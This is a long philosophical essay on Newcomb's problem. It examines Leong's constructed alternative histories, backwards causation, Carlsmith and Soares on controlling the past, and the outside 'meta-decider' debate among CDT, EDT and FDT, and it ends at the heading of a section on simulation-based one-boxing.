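Leong starts with a student who has a test on Friday and must decide whether to study or go to the beach. The student believes the universe is deterministic, infers the result has been fixed since the start of time, and concludes there is no point in studying. The student mistakenly treats the result as fixed but the choice as still open. Under determinism both are fixed, and the result is fixed partly because the choice is.

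Leong separates two ways of looking at the situation. "Raw reality" contains only what actually happens, so the student has one possible act and nothing to decide. "Augmented reality" also contains alternatives that the student has made up in order to decide. Replying to a reader, he expressed the difference as two sets of possible worlds:

| | Raw reality | Augmented reality |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Either "study and pass" or "beach and fail", but not both | "Study and pass" and "beach and fail" |
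| A one-boxer facing two transparent boxes | "One box and a million" | "One box and a million" and "two boxes and a thousand" |

The student knows that the raw set contains exactly one world, but not which one. Deciding means going through the available worlds and picking the best, so it has to use the augmented set. Studying would be pointless if the augmented set had a single result, and the student wrongly infers that it does from the raw set having one.

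### Building an alternative to the actual history

Few people would quarrel with this treatment of the student. Leong extends it to Newcomb's problem by letting the constructed worlds differ in their pasts as well as their futures. He assumes determinism and a perfect predictor. For a player who is in fact going to take both boxes, his method works as follows:

1. Start with the actual history. The predictor examines a two-boxer at noon and leaves the opaque box empty, and the player takes both boxes at five.
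2. Change the choice, so that the player takes only the opaque box.
3. Work backwards to a past that would lead to this choice without breaking any law of nature. In that past, the player arrives at noon with a different way of thinking.
4. Run the laws forwards from there. The predictor examines a one-boxer and fills the box, and the player takes it and gets $1,000,000.

Leong gives two reasons for allowing the third step. First, an alternative has to differ from the actual history somewhere, so a box that is actually empty need not be empty in the alternative. Second, if we change only the choice and what follows it, we get someone who is a two-boxer until the last moment and then magically takes one box. Leong thinks people want an alternative to be something that could have happened, and he thinks this could not have.

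Lewis, who excluded backtracking from the standard reading of counterfactuals, accepted an alternative history that breaks a law of nature but contains no contradiction. So when Leong calls such a history inconsistent, he means inconsistent with our laws. He ranks keeping the laws unbroken above keeping the past unchanged, while Lewis ranked them the other way round. Leong's ranking is more a preference than something he has proved. Still, two-boxers can't avoid the issue by sticking to the facts. As *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* points out, anyone who claims that one-boxing changes nothing is comparing what happens with a purely hypothetical alternative. Gallow keeps both the laws and the past, but he doesn't combine them into the single complete history that Leong's method needs.

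The method has an advantage over FDT. An FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't, which contradicts logic. Leong's imagined one-boxer instead computes a different function, having had a different way of thinking all along. He says it is misleading to claim "if I made a different choice, then the past would be different". He means that a version of the player who would choose differently belongs to a history with a different past. Schwarz's suggested repair for FDT, in which the agent supposes that they are the kind of agent who chooses a given act, is much the same.

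### Working backwards and causing backwards

Leong argues that changing a choice and then adjusting the past to fit doesn't involve backwards causation, because the working backwards is something people do while they construct the alternative, not an event in the resulting history. A novelist might decide how a story ends and then rewrite the opening chapters to lead up to it, but in the story the early events still cause the late ones. In Leong's finished alternative, the examination leads to the forecast, the forecast leads the predictor to fill the box, and the player opens it hours later. The same laws as in our history carry earlier states into later ones, and in most cases entropy increases in the same direction.

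This would settle the matter if we could identify causes and effects by inspecting a single history, but many people who write about causation think we can't. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* argues that talk of causality is mainly talk of counterfactuals, and illustrates this with an electrical resistor. Suppose a supply puts 10 volts across a 5-ohm resistor, so 2 amps flow. A 10-ohm resistor would have cut the current to 1 amp if the supply keeps the voltage constant, or raised the voltage to 20 volts if it keeps the current constant. The actual readings are the same in both cases, and the causal difference appears only when we ask what would have happened with another resistor.

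By that standard, we have to compare Leong's histories with each other, not just check that every cause within them comes before its effect. In both the one-box and the two-box history, the forecast matches the player's choice, so if the player had chosen differently, the forecast would have been different. If causation is simply this kind of dependence, as Lewis roughly thought, and if Leong has the right counterfactuals, then the choice causes the forecast.

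Leong anticipates the objection. He says that even if causation is a relation between counterfactuals, we can't show that it runs backwards by pointing to the process that generated them. He adds that the counterfactuals' having different pasts isn't enough either, because treating it as enough would conflate two distinct concepts. He is right about the process, but the objection is about the histories it produces. His second reply needs an account of causation that distinguishes the two concepts, and he doesn't choose one.

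The intervention test would let Leong avoid backwards causation, since forcing the player's choice at five would not change the forecast, even though a player who had chosen differently for their own reasons would have had a different past. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, recommends a related division between the counterfactuals we use when we want to control something and those we use when we reason from evidence. Fernandes thinks Lewis-style accounts go wrong by using one relation for both purposes. But two-boxers will welcome this division, because they will classify Leong's counterfactuals as evidential and choosing a box as a matter of control. Leong therefore still has to explain why his counterfactuals are the ones to use in deciding.

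### "So what?"

Leong's second defense is that if people insist on defining backwards causation so that a different past is enough for it, he would concede that it exists and ask, "So what?" This seems right as far as physics goes. The player can't send a message to noon, and nothing happens in the deliberation room that a two-boxer would have to explain differently. Calling this dependence backwards causation would only rename something Leong had already accepted.

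The label matters to followers of CDT, however, because they rate acts by what they cause. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, show this with an example Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying "Click!" so that nobody will have sent him a bill the day before.

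Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging the man tuppence for each "Click!" Whether or not the envelope contains a bill, he saves tuppence by keeping quiet. Dummett at first called the connection "quasi-causal", because he held that causes start processes and their effects come later in those processes, but by 1964 he was calling such cases backwards causality. The facts about the envelopes are the same under either description, but CDT recommends keeping quiet if the connection is only quasi-causal and paying if it is causal.

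Price and Liu use this to ask why causation should guide a rational agent. If two-boxers identify causes by a rule that doesn't mention rationality, such as the rule that no cause comes later than its effect, they have to explain why a sensible person should respect that rule even with envelopes like these. If they count as causes whatever it is rational to use as a means, CDT can't settle a disputed case. So Leong's "So what?" is stronger than it looks, because a two-boxer can't reject his counterfactuals just by calling them backwards causation.

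The definition also has more unwelcome consequences than he suggests, because it applies far beyond Newcomb's problem. In an old example of P. B. Downing's, Jim quarreled with Jacob yesterday and is too proud to ask him for a favor today. If Jim had asked, it would have to have been because there was no quarrel. On the proposed definition, asking for a favor today would therefore have caused there to be no quarrel yesterday, yet nobody would advise Jim to ask for a favor in order to undo the quarrel. The philosopher David Albert, who believes that people can sometimes cause past events, faces a similar problem. Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation: Harder Than It Looks*, observes that Albert's view, taken at face value, makes backward causation widespread, and tries to block that consequence.

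Leong treats transparent boxes the same way as opaque ones, so he can't say that Jim's case differs because Jim remembers the quarrel while Newcomb's player can't see into the box. When the boxes are transparent, Leong's player sees the million and still counts "two boxes and a thousand" as the alternative to leaving the visible $1,000 alone. The label is therefore harmless only if Leong can explain why the forecast should vary with the choice when the quarrel should not.

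### Leong's case that backwards causation is not absurd

Leong had less reason than most to fear the label, because he had argued in a separate post that backwards causation might not be so ridiculous. He wrote as a non-physicist hoping to start a discussion, and offered three considerations:

- Physicists often treat time as a fourth dimension alongside the three of space. Of two blocks side by side, either can be the left one, depending on where you stand. If A causes B, perhaps we may equally well describe B as causing A backwards.
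- According to relativity, observers moving differently disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. There is then no single present to move from past to future, and we should trust our intuitions about time less.
- Many of the laws of physics work equally well in both directions, and people often explain the direction of time by the increase of entropy (roughly, disorder). In a world where entropy decreased, causation would seem to us to run backwards.

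A reader with training in physics disputed all three. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if no light signal could pass from one to the other, so they would all agree that a forecast at noon came before a choice made in the same building at five. Some equations, such as the one for the spread of heat, break down when run backwards, just as nobody can work out the shape of a glass from the puddle its water left. The reader also saw no reason to expect entropy to fall in a world that started with high entropy. He was willing to use backwards causation as a modeling tool wherever it helped.

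Another reader doubted that it would help here, partly because we can always ask about a version of the problem without the backwards influence. The analogy with the two blocks also gives no reason to treat the medical cases differently from Newcomb's problem, which almost every one-boxer wants to do. If every effect equally causes its causes, then eating the food in the medical cases causes the gene as much as one-boxing causes the forecast.

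### How much of the past to change

A reader of Leong's 2021 post asked why he needed constructed alternatives at all, since one could work out what kind of student passes the test, or what kind of agent ends up with the million, without mentioning decisions. Leong replied that considering several possible raw realities already brings in counterfactuals, because only one of them is real and the rest exist in our description of the world. He is right if the agents being compared are merely possible. Someone could avoid counterfactuals by looking only at real agents, for instance by surveying a thousand past players and finding that the one-boxers left richer. But two-boxers have always accepted that one-boxers leave richer, and the survey doesn't show what a particular player would have found in the box had they chosen otherwise.

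More seriously, Leong has no rule for how much of the past to alter. He admits that he lacks a complete theory of counterfactuals, and he had already given up an earlier account of them. His consistency requirement excludes some alternatives, but it can leave too many or exclude the wrong ones.

Suppose a gene causes a disease and also compels everyone who has it, and nobody else, to eat a certain food. The only lawful history in which an eater abstains is one where they lack the gene and stay healthy. Under Leong's four steps, good health would count in favor of abstaining, just as the million counts in favor of one-boxing. If the gene only makes people more inclined to eat the food, there are lawful histories in which an eater abstains with the gene and others in which they abstain without it, and the requirement that the history be lawful doesn't determine which to use.

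A natural repair would be to change the past as little as the laws allow. But the smallest change might be microscopic, like the differences in Dorr's account, and a predictor who relied on brain scans would miss it and still forecast two boxes. Against such a predictor, this rule favors two-boxing. Leong's predictor can't make that mistake, because he stipulates that it is never wrong. In most versions, though, the predictor is right perhaps 99% of the time, so each act goes with two possible histories, one with a correct forecast and one with a wrong forecast. The same reader suggested attaching a probability to each world. Giving the accurate forecasts 0.99 makes one-boxing the better choice, but the 0.99 comes from the predictor's record, not from the way the histories were built. The method then uses the same calculation as EDT and adds an account of where the different pasts come from.

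### Carlsmith on controlling the past

Leong tries to make the different past sound unremarkable, whereas the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it wild and disorienting in *Can you control the past?* (2021). Carlsmith claims that people can "control" events they have no causal interaction with, including past ones.

Carlsmith's main example is a stricter version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it far away, and give you both identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand. Unless a computer malfunctions, you will both do the same thing, so Carlsmith thinks keeping the thousand is crazy. If you want some words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own, even if light would take years to travel between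 you.

Carlsmith extends the argument to the past by supposing that the copying took place on Monday and that you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with the program, already determined your choice. After choosing, you could run an untouched copy of your Monday self and watch it make the same choice. Carlsmith infers that by choosing on Friday you settle what will always have been true of Monday. He denies that this changes Monday, since Monday was never first one way and then another. But he says a deterministic future is just as fixed, and we don't usually conclude that we can't control it.

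He also uses Drescher's idea of playing Newcomb's problem over and over with toy money before playing for real. The opaque box is full whenever you take only that box and empty whenever you take both, even if you change your mind at the last second or follow some absurd rule. After enough rounds, you would feel that you were deciding what the box contained. Carlsmith admits to an opposite intuition, which he illustrates with another example from Drescher. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you every time that taking both would leave you richer.

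Toy rounds are good evidence that the forecast reliably matches the choice. They don't show whether you control the forecast or whether the forecast and your choice have a common cause, since a predictor who had studied your mind closely enough would produce the same results. When a reader argued that physics and what we know of history should convince us that we can't influence the past, Carlsmith answered that nobody was disputing the physics. The disagreement is over whether to treat the past as fixed when deciding, which is also what Leong and the two-boxers disagree about.

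Another reader objected that Carlsmith can't dismiss one outcome as impossible and keep another that is equally impossible. Carlsmith disregards the case where you cooperate and your copy defects, because the setup rules it out. But if the program is one that defects, the setup also rules out both of you cooperating. "If you had cooperated, your copy would have too" and "if you had cooperated, your copy would still have defected" then both start from a contradiction, from which anything follows.

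Leong's approach gives a reason to keep mutual cooperation and drop the mixed outcome, provided that we let the program vary while keeping the copying accurate. If the authorities had started with a different program, they would have made two cooperators without breaking any law. To get one cooperator and one defector, something would have had to go wrong with the copying or with one of the computers. A follower of CDT instead holds the copy's behavior fixed and lets the match fail. Leong's consistency requirement favors varying the program more clearly here than it does with a fallible predictor, because perfect copying leaves no lawful way for the two to choose differently.

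### Soares on being in several places

Nate Soares, one of FDT's inventors, sent Carlsmith notes on the essay. He attributed the sense of magic to the assumption that "you" refers to a single physical thing. He argued that if exactly the same mind is running in two rooms, there is no further fact about which one is you. On his view you are in both rooms, so it isn't surprising that the same words end up on both whiteboards.

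Applied to time, this means you may exist at several dates and affect what comes after each. Some of what follows your earlier instance comes before your later one, so in that sense you can affect your own past. But you can't affect anything before your first instance.

A predictor doesn't usually contain a full copy of the player, so Soares distinguishes the person from their decision algorithm, a much smaller part. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can't tell what picture you would draw but can easily tell whether you will one-box. By working out what your algorithm returns, Omicron runs it in the relevant sense. That earlier run affects what is in the box, and the later run, in your head, affects which boxes you take. Soares therefore denies that he personally can control the past, but says his algorithm controls the future that follows each place where it runs.

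Carlsmith replied that it would still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self. He could imagine feeling some control over another person who reasoned the same way, though he suspected this would soon become an argument about how to talk. Soares thought the shared calculation would then control both people, and neither would control the other.

On Soares's account, every effect comes after a run of the algorithm, so there is no backwards causation. But this works only if the predictor reasons about the algorithm. If it uses nationality or eye color, no earlier run affects the box. Even with Omicron, the run at noon has finished before the player starts to deliberate. To compare the two acts, the player has to suppose that the algorithm returned something else in both runs. Schwarz found this supposition incoherent when the algorithm is a fixed function. Leong avoids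 it by imagining a player who had a different algorithm before noon, and so has to say how much else about the past would have been different.

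## The worry that nobody chooses from outside the universe, 2022 to 2026

Unlike Leong's account, Casper's depends on a designer. They discussed this difference around July 2022, in a call and then in comments under Casper's post. Leong granted that FDT involves no backwards causation if we accept a higher-level decision about which decision procedure to run, and he called the explanation elegant. But he found it strange to imagine making a decision outside the universe, and thought people should stop and puzzle over it.

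Casper writes only about choosing the code that will enter a game. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), Leong reads the post as describing an agent outside the universe who uses CDT to choose the code of an agent inside. This reading is natural because no designer inside the world acts early enough if the predictor can use all of the world's history. Leong calls the outside agent a meta-decider.

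Casper says we can treat a person as an object, whose behavior follows from the state of the world, or as an agent, when we ask what kind of agent to be or to build. Leong's distinction between raw and augmented reality is much the same. He considered his version more general because it assumes less about what a decision is, and Casper's easier to grasp because it gives people something concrete to choose.

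### Which decision theory the outsider uses

Casper's outsider follows CDT and picks code that follows FDT. Leong asked whether this reasoning is self-defeating. If Newcomb's problem shows that CDT is mistaken, it is unclear why anyone should trust CDT when it recommends FDT.

His answer relies on reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit together. Everyone has to reason from some standpoint, so people start with the ideas they have. Someone who starts with CDT finds that it recommends a different theory, whereas FDT appears to recommend itself, so they switch to FDT and stay there. Leong admits that this is circular but thinks it is at least a plausible way to handle circular reasoning. Casper replied that he didn't especially care whether the argument undermined itself.

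That indifference is defensible, because two-boxers already separate the best code from the rational act. CDT would undermine itself only if it recommended FDT as the truth about rational choice, and it recommends it merely as useful equipment. (Strictly, it recommends Son-of-CDT.)

But if CDT isn't inconsistent, reflective equilibrium doesn't require anyone to abandon it. A two-boxer who keeps CDT as the standard for acts, and installs one-boxing code when there is time, also has views that fit together. Leong allows for something like this when he says one could remove the tension in a different order, holding different assumptions fixed.

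### The mind police

Leong's argument also needs FDT to recommend itself, and Casper doubted that any sensible theory always does. He imagined a powerful agent, called the mind police, that reads the source code of the agents it meets and destroys those that use decision theory X. An agent using X would do better to overwrite its code if it learned that the mind police were coming. X can be any theory, including FDT. Casper suggested separating static theories, which never overwrite themselves, from "autoupdatable" ones, which might, but he noted that the mind police could also destroy agents for being autoupdatable. Leong conceded that he had been too quick to assume that the theory used outside the universe should be the same as the one used inside it.

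A comment that had appeared under Casper's post by July 2026 makes the distinction more precise by contrasting two predictors. Omega responds only to the choices you are disposed to make. Alpha reads your code and rewards you with Heaven only if you decide by picking the first option in alphabetical order. It punishes agents who reach the same choice by a different computation. The commenter, who defends logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT, argues that a follower of LDT can agree that "Alphabetizing Decision Theory" is the most useful theory to have if you are about to meet Alpha, and still call it irrational.

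The commenter's claim, then, is that LDT recommends itself wherever payoffs depend only on which choices an agent is disposed to make. CDT doesn't, because Newcomb's problem is one such case and CDT prefers a different successor for it. This makes LDT more stable. A two-boxer can still say that this advantage concerns which code is useful, and that LDT's own treatment of Alpha shows how far usefulness and rationality can differ.

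Alpha is also a problem for anyone who hopes to benefit by doing what an outsider would have wanted. Suppose you run LDT and Alpha examines you. You work out that an outsider would have given you alphabetizing code, so you pick the option that comes first alphabetically. Alpha punishes you anyway, because you reached that option by thinking about outsiders. Newcomb's predictor ignores how a player reaches a choice, so it is easy to overlook the difference between having a program and producing its output.

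### What the outsider would have to know

One of Casper's readers raised a more practical problem: there may be no right code to choose in advance. The example builds on a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in a desert and will rescue you only if they predict that you will pay once you are safe. A CDT agent sees no reason to pay after reaching town, so the driver leaves it there, whereas an FDT agent pays and lives. Suppose, though, that some drivers strand people in the desert to charge them for the rescue. These drivers ignore agents who would never pay. An FDT agent that can recognize such a trap will refuse to pay, so the drivers have a reason to make traps look like accidents.

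Some made-up figures show what the choice of code depends on. Let death be as bad as losing $1,000,000, and let a rescue cost $100,000. Let b be the chance of getting stranded by accident, and a the additional chance that someone strands you on purpose if you are known to pay. If you can't tell traps from accidents, then:

expected loss with code that pays = (a + b) × 100,000

expected loss with code that refuses = b × 1,000,000

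Code that pays does better if a is less than nine times b, and code that refuses does better if traps are more common than that. The reader suspected that anyone living among accurate predictors would meet traps more often than accidents, and leaned toward CDT.

Casper answered that this is a hard question about probabilities but no longer a philosophical one. He is right that it doesn't refute his framework, and the stipulations of Newcomb's problem supply the probabilities. However, an outsider who picks one program for an agent's whole life would need probabilities for every predictor the agent might meet. Choosing the best program from outside is well defined only once someone has specified those probabilities.

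### A chooser with no past

Leong then wondered whether the meta-decider needs CDT, EDT or FDT at all. Those theories disagree about Newcomb's problem because they treat the player's past differently, and a chooser outside the universe has no past. Such a chooser could simply compare the results and take the best one. But Leong dropped the idea in the same comment, because he saw no reason for people inside the universe to care about that chooser's choice when they know nobody is choosing from outside.

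He took it up again in *Decisions*, a later post that starts from three claims:

- Nothing settles what people will choose before they choose it.
- While someone is deciding, the past and present are fixed independently of the decision.
- Each state of a person's brain leads to only one choice.

If all three were true, different choices would require different brain states, yet the brain state would have to stay the same. Leong gives up the first claim. (A reader objected that quantum physics refutes determinism. Leong had already answered in a note that quantum physics makes the probabilities determined, which leaves no more room for free will than determinism does.) He then constructs one complete, lawful history for each option, as in his earlier account, and describes deciding as though an agent outside these histories were picking the best one.

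We now need to know how the outside agent decides, which may seem only to move the problem up a level. Leong replies that the problem needn't recur. We had to revise our ordinary picture of choice because the contents of the box depended on the player's decision. The predictor might seem to be forecasting the outside agent too, since that agent's selection determines what the player does, but Leong places the agent in a separate timeline, neither before nor after the forecast. Nothing in the agent's past depends on its selection in a way that matters, so it can choose in the ordinary, naive sense.

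The picture is coherent, but the outsider's lack of a past doesn't produce the verdict. Another outsider, equally free of any past, might be able to reach into the universe only at five o'clock and set the player's act by hand. This one would take both boxes. What an outsider recommends depends on what it is able to set:

| What the outsider sets | What happens to the forecast | Better option |
|---|---|---|
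| The act at five o'clock | It stays the same | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| The code before the examination, with a 99% accurate predictor | It usually matches the code | One-boxing code, by $979,000 |
| A complete lawful history, with a perfect predictor | It always matches the choice | One box, by $999,000 |

Leong's argument for one-boxing therefore depends on his reasons for offering the outsider complete histories. He thinks that in problems like Newcomb's we must carry at least some consequences of a different choice backwards. He knows of no good way to carry only some of them, so he thinks we may as well carry them all. He concedes that this isn't conclusive. He also mentions a drawback. If the box is full in one history and empty in the other, the two players seem to face different problems, and it is unclear whether comparing them is fair. Two-boxers have always objected to that comparison.

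### Why anyone inside should care

In the exchange with Casper, Leong offered a partial answer to his own worry about why the meta-decider matters. Inside the universe, people sometimes write a robot's code before deploying it. The robot probably has a good algorithm if its code matches what someone would have chosen when preparing it for a wide variety of circumstances. Leong suggested that perhaps the same test can be applied to agents that nobody programmed. He added that using this model requires justifying it, which involves a decision made inside the universe. He concluded that there was, after all, a reason to want the inside and outside theories to match.

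The analogy gives a sensible way to evaluate robots, but it is less clear how a robot should use that evaluation. Suppose a two-boxing robot works out, after the forecast has been made, that a good programmer would have made it a one-boxer. It is too late to affect the forecast, so the robot needs some further reason to act as though it had been programmed well.

A reader of *Decisions* suggested instead that the outsider is a more ignorant version of the agent, one that doesn't know which possible world it is in. The agent's counterparts in all of those worlds share this version of themselves, so they can coordinate by following its policy. Each agent decides which version's advice to follow by judging the nature of that version before looking at the advice. The reader acknowledged that a version that knows too little can't work out a policy, so somebody has to decide how much it should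 forget.

The July 2026 proposal *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly replaces the outsider with the agent's own past self. Both suggestions give the agent a more familiar adviser than a being outside the universe. But ignorance alone doesn't lead an adviser to recommend one-boxing, because the player in the standard problem has also learned nothing about what is in the opaque box. An adviser who treats the forecast as fixed will still recommend taking both boxes. To recommend one-boxing, the adviser must also regard the forecast as varying with its advice, and one-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about whether to do that.

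### What chose the code that chose the code?

Another of Casper's readers asked how an agent could choose its source code. If source code determines an agent's decisions, then the agent's existing code determines which new code it chooses. Earlier code determined that existing code, and so on without end. The reader added that if an agent could pick its code freely, followers of CDT and EDT would pick whatever code did well in Newcomb's problem, just as a follower of FDT would.

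An outside chooser ends the series only because we exempt it from the rule that decisions come from code. Leong makes this exemption when he lets his outside agent decide in the naive way. Someone who thinks that every decision is, by its nature, a choice of code can't make it.

In the most successful reply in the thread, another reader gave up the claim that agents choose their source code, and wrote that they choose only what sort of source code it is. A program that hasn't finished running may be one that pays the driver after a rescue or one that doesn't, and running it determines which. The text of the program stays the same throughout, and predictors respond to how the program behaves.

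The same reader compared this with a method that computer scientists use to define what programs mean. They start with the least informative description of a program's behavior, then repeatedly use the program to work out further details from those already established, until there is nothing left to add. For a program facing Newcomb's predictor, the description might begin empty, then record the winnings that the program calculates for each option, and finally record that it returns "one box". Everything that depends on the program's behavior, including a good forecast of it, depends on the final description.

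This avoids the regress, since nothing has to select the program. A third reader said more briefly that if you pick A, your source code will have been such that you picked A. The person who had asked about the regress remarked that this sounds like what anyone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism means by choosing, and that EDT has no difficulty with it either. That seems right. A follower of CDT can also say that, by taking both boxes, they settle what sort of program they are. The reply to the regress explains how a fixed program can make a choice, but it doesn't favor any decision theory.

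One reader went further and thought it meaningless to ask which box the player should take, because any "should" is already part of the player's code. According to this reader, we can sensibly ask only what the predictor forecast. The same reasoning would rule out evaluating any choice determined by code, yet people can still ask whether a chess program's next move is a good one.

### Determining the past without changing it

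The defender of LDT had a similar objection to Casper's slogan that decision theory is about which source code to run. The defender argued that an LDT agent chooses an output, not an algorithm.

In the commenter's example, Omega unexpectedly tells you that it will give you $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now. Someone else will pay you $1,000 to keep your hand down. The example involves no forecast and no box. LDT recommends raising your hand. According to the commenter, doing so controls and determines a complicated logical fact about the universe a minute earlier but doesn't change that fact, which was true all along because LDT agents produce whichever output pays best. A CDT agent keeps its hand down for the $1,000, unless it had a chance to rewrite itself before the minute began.

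Arif Ahmed uses a similar case against CDT, which Schwarz examines in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. In his example, you want to raise your hand, but you also want the world to have been in a certain state 10,000 years ago, and the laws connect that state with your lowering your hand. Followers of CDT reason that nothing they do now affects what happened then, so they may as well raise their hand and satisfy the first desire. Ahmed thinks you should obviously lower it. He defends EDT, so he needs only the connection between the act and the ancient state and doesn't have to claim that the agent controls anything. The case for giving up a small reward in examples like these therefore doesn't depend on LDT.

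Whether the commenter's "determining" amounts to backwards causation depends on what would have been the case if you had kept your hand still. The universe might have been in a different physical state a minute earlier, one that led to your keeping still. This is an alternative of Leong's kind, with a different past. Or the universe might have been in the same state, but with different logical implications. This requires supposing, as FDT does, that a fixed computation returned something it didn't. The commenter avoids both a signal to the past and an outside chooser, but LDT still needs an account of one of these suppositions and of why it should guide the choice.

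### Other theories that put the chooser outside

Leong's worry would count against Casper in particular only if other theories didn't need an outsider. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the modern theory of interventions, discussed this in the epilogue to his textbook on causality. The equations of physics work equally well in either direction, so they don't distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A". According to Pearl, the two claims correspond to different models. In the model for "A causes B", we remove the equation for A and set A by hand, and in the other we do this to B.

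Pearl imagines Bertrand Russell asking how there can be two models when all the equations of physics describe one world. Pearl concedes that if a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside to do the manipulating. Scientists avoid this by studying a piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. Something outside that piece can then intervene on it, which gives a direction from cause to effect.

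CDT relies on the same arrangement. When the player imagines setting their act to "one box" while everything earlier stays the same, they treat their choice as entering the model from outside. Leonard Savage's theory, the basis of classical decision theory, predates causal models but has a related difficulty. It defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz considers a state in which the laws and the past together guarantee that you lower your hand, and that by doing so you signal the truth. Savage's theory must also assign a consequence to raising your hand in that state, that of signaling a falsehood, even though the state rules out raising it.

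Schwarz mentions an attractive way to make sense of this, which is that the laws of nature might also specify what would follow if one event were replaced by another. The laws would then imply both that you lower your hand and what would have happened if another event had replaced that one. Even this ordinary case relies on something like an imagined intervention from outside.

### Large worlds and small ones

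Yudkowsky had wanted to do without the outsider because he considered it a virtue for a decision theory to be compatible with a "grand-system" view, which covers the whole universe and draws no special boundary around the person deciding. The physicist Hugh Everett had a comparable motive for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, since no observer can be outside the system under study if that system is the universe.

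A 2026 blog post replies by drawing on the blogger's experience with quantum chemistry software. To calculate the color of a dye, the blogger enters the positions of the atoms in one molecule. The model leaves out the experimenter and the measuring instrument, and represents the surrounding liquid with a single adjusted constant. This "petty-system" view excludes whatever the calculation doesn't need, and doesn't separate minds from matter.

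The blogger reads Savage in the same spirit. By "the world" Savage meant the object of interest, which in one of his examples is an egg that may be rotten. In Newcomb's problem, that is just the money in the boxes, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever they contain. The blogger thinks taking both is the wrong answer, but that this is how the classical theory should be applied, unless one simply says that the problem is outside its scope. Nozick, by contrast, took "the world" to include everything. Savage considered letting it mean the entire history of the universe, but objected that this was vague. He apparently didn't notice that the history would include the act.

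A small model can also contain the agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could use each other's source code. A program in such a tournament decides the way a chess program decides on a move, and the blogger regards the setup as a logic puzzle with a clear answer. Someone who reads the code of Dai's program for Newcomb's problem can likewise see that one function produces both the forecast and the choice. That reader is outside the small world of the model while still inside the universe.

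Real players don't choose from outside the universe. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), illustrated the difference in 2018 with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function that turns his commands into results. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She can't send it commands from outside, and her future actions are facts about that world.

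Emmy can make mistakes that Alexei can't. Suppose an agent may take either $5 or $10 and reasons by proving statements about its own behavior. If it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because in elementary logic an if-then statement of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false. A badly designed agent can prove this statement before choosing, take the $5 because of it, and thereby make it true. To compare her options sensibly, Emmy needs a substitute for the controller, such as an imagined outside chooser.

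The strangeness that Leong noticed is therefore widespread, but some of these outside choices are easier to test than others. An experimenter can set an act from outside, as CDT does, by letting a coin flip that the predictor didn't foresee decide it. A programmer can act as Casper's designer if the examination comes later. Nobody can choose the entire universe, so we have no experiment that shows what such a choice would change.

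### A model or a claim about choosing

*stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, by the same author as the July 2026 commitment proposal, argues that defenders of FDT can't treat all this as mere modeling. FDT agents win more, which is a reason to become one in advance, as nearly everyone accepts. But that reason doesn't cover an AI that someone creates and immediately blackmails, before it has had time to commit itself to anything. The author thinks that explaining why this AI should refuse to pay requires an unusual claim about reality, for instance that the AI might be inside an abstract computation. The author finds such claims appealing and only wants their defenders to state them openly.

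Several readers answered that people can use a model to decide without claiming it is literally true. A mathematician can believe in truths about numbers without believing in a realm where numbers exist. People assign probabilities to one-time events without supposing that the universe branches. Even CDT compares acts that a deterministic agent will not perform. The author replied that FDT agents go further, because an agent that refuses blackmail may be imagining that its current situation is impossible.

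One reader offered poker as a case where people accept such reasoning without any metaphysics. The reader said that a player following an equilibrium strategy must sometimes fold because of a dice roll, even though raising would make more money. The author answered that players usually meet repeatedly, so ordinary causal benefits explain the policy. A more basic flaw in the example is that a player in equilibrium randomizes only between moves that do equally well against the opponent's strategy, so folding because of the dice loses no money in expectation. Refusing blackmail or leaving the $1,000 behind, however, leaves the agent worse off by CDT's standards.

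Another reader gave a better reply, which was that someone with ordinary views about what exists can hold that an act is good if it belongs to the strategy that wins most. This shows the author is wrong to think only metaphysics could fill the gap. But the author responded by asking in what sense refusing wins for the newly created AI, which will be worse off if it refuses. The answer has to be a claim about what makes an act rational, and a model of an outside chooser can't establish that claim.

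So the meta-decider is harmless as a way of calculating which code would do best, and even a two-boxer could use it to program a robot. It is much harder to accept as an account of what choosing is, because it attributes every real decision to someone who doesn't exist and leaves that person's own decision unexplained. Leong's robot analogy falls between these two uses. The player is supposed to act as an outsider would have programmed them to act. This requires no influence on the past and no belief in outsiders, but a two-boxer can fully understand the proposal and still see no reason to follow it.

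## One-boxing because you may be the predictor's simulation

A two-boxer would have a reason to take one box if their choice came before the predictor filled it. This could happen if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the player's thoughts in detail. The simulated player seems to be standing in front of two boxes, thinks the problem over and chooses, and the predictor then uses that choice to decide whether to fill the real box. If the simulation is good enough, players can't tell whether they are the real player or the earlier simulation.

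```
                     +---->  simulated choice  ---->  contents of the box  --+
   player's state  --|                                                       +---->  money
                     +---->  real choice  -----------------------------------+
```

The causal diagram for this argument is the common-cause diagram with the simulation's choice in place of the prediction. All the arrows run forwards in time, and nobody chooses from outside the universe. CDT can still recommend one-boxing, because the player may be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box.

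### Aaronson's copy inside the predictor

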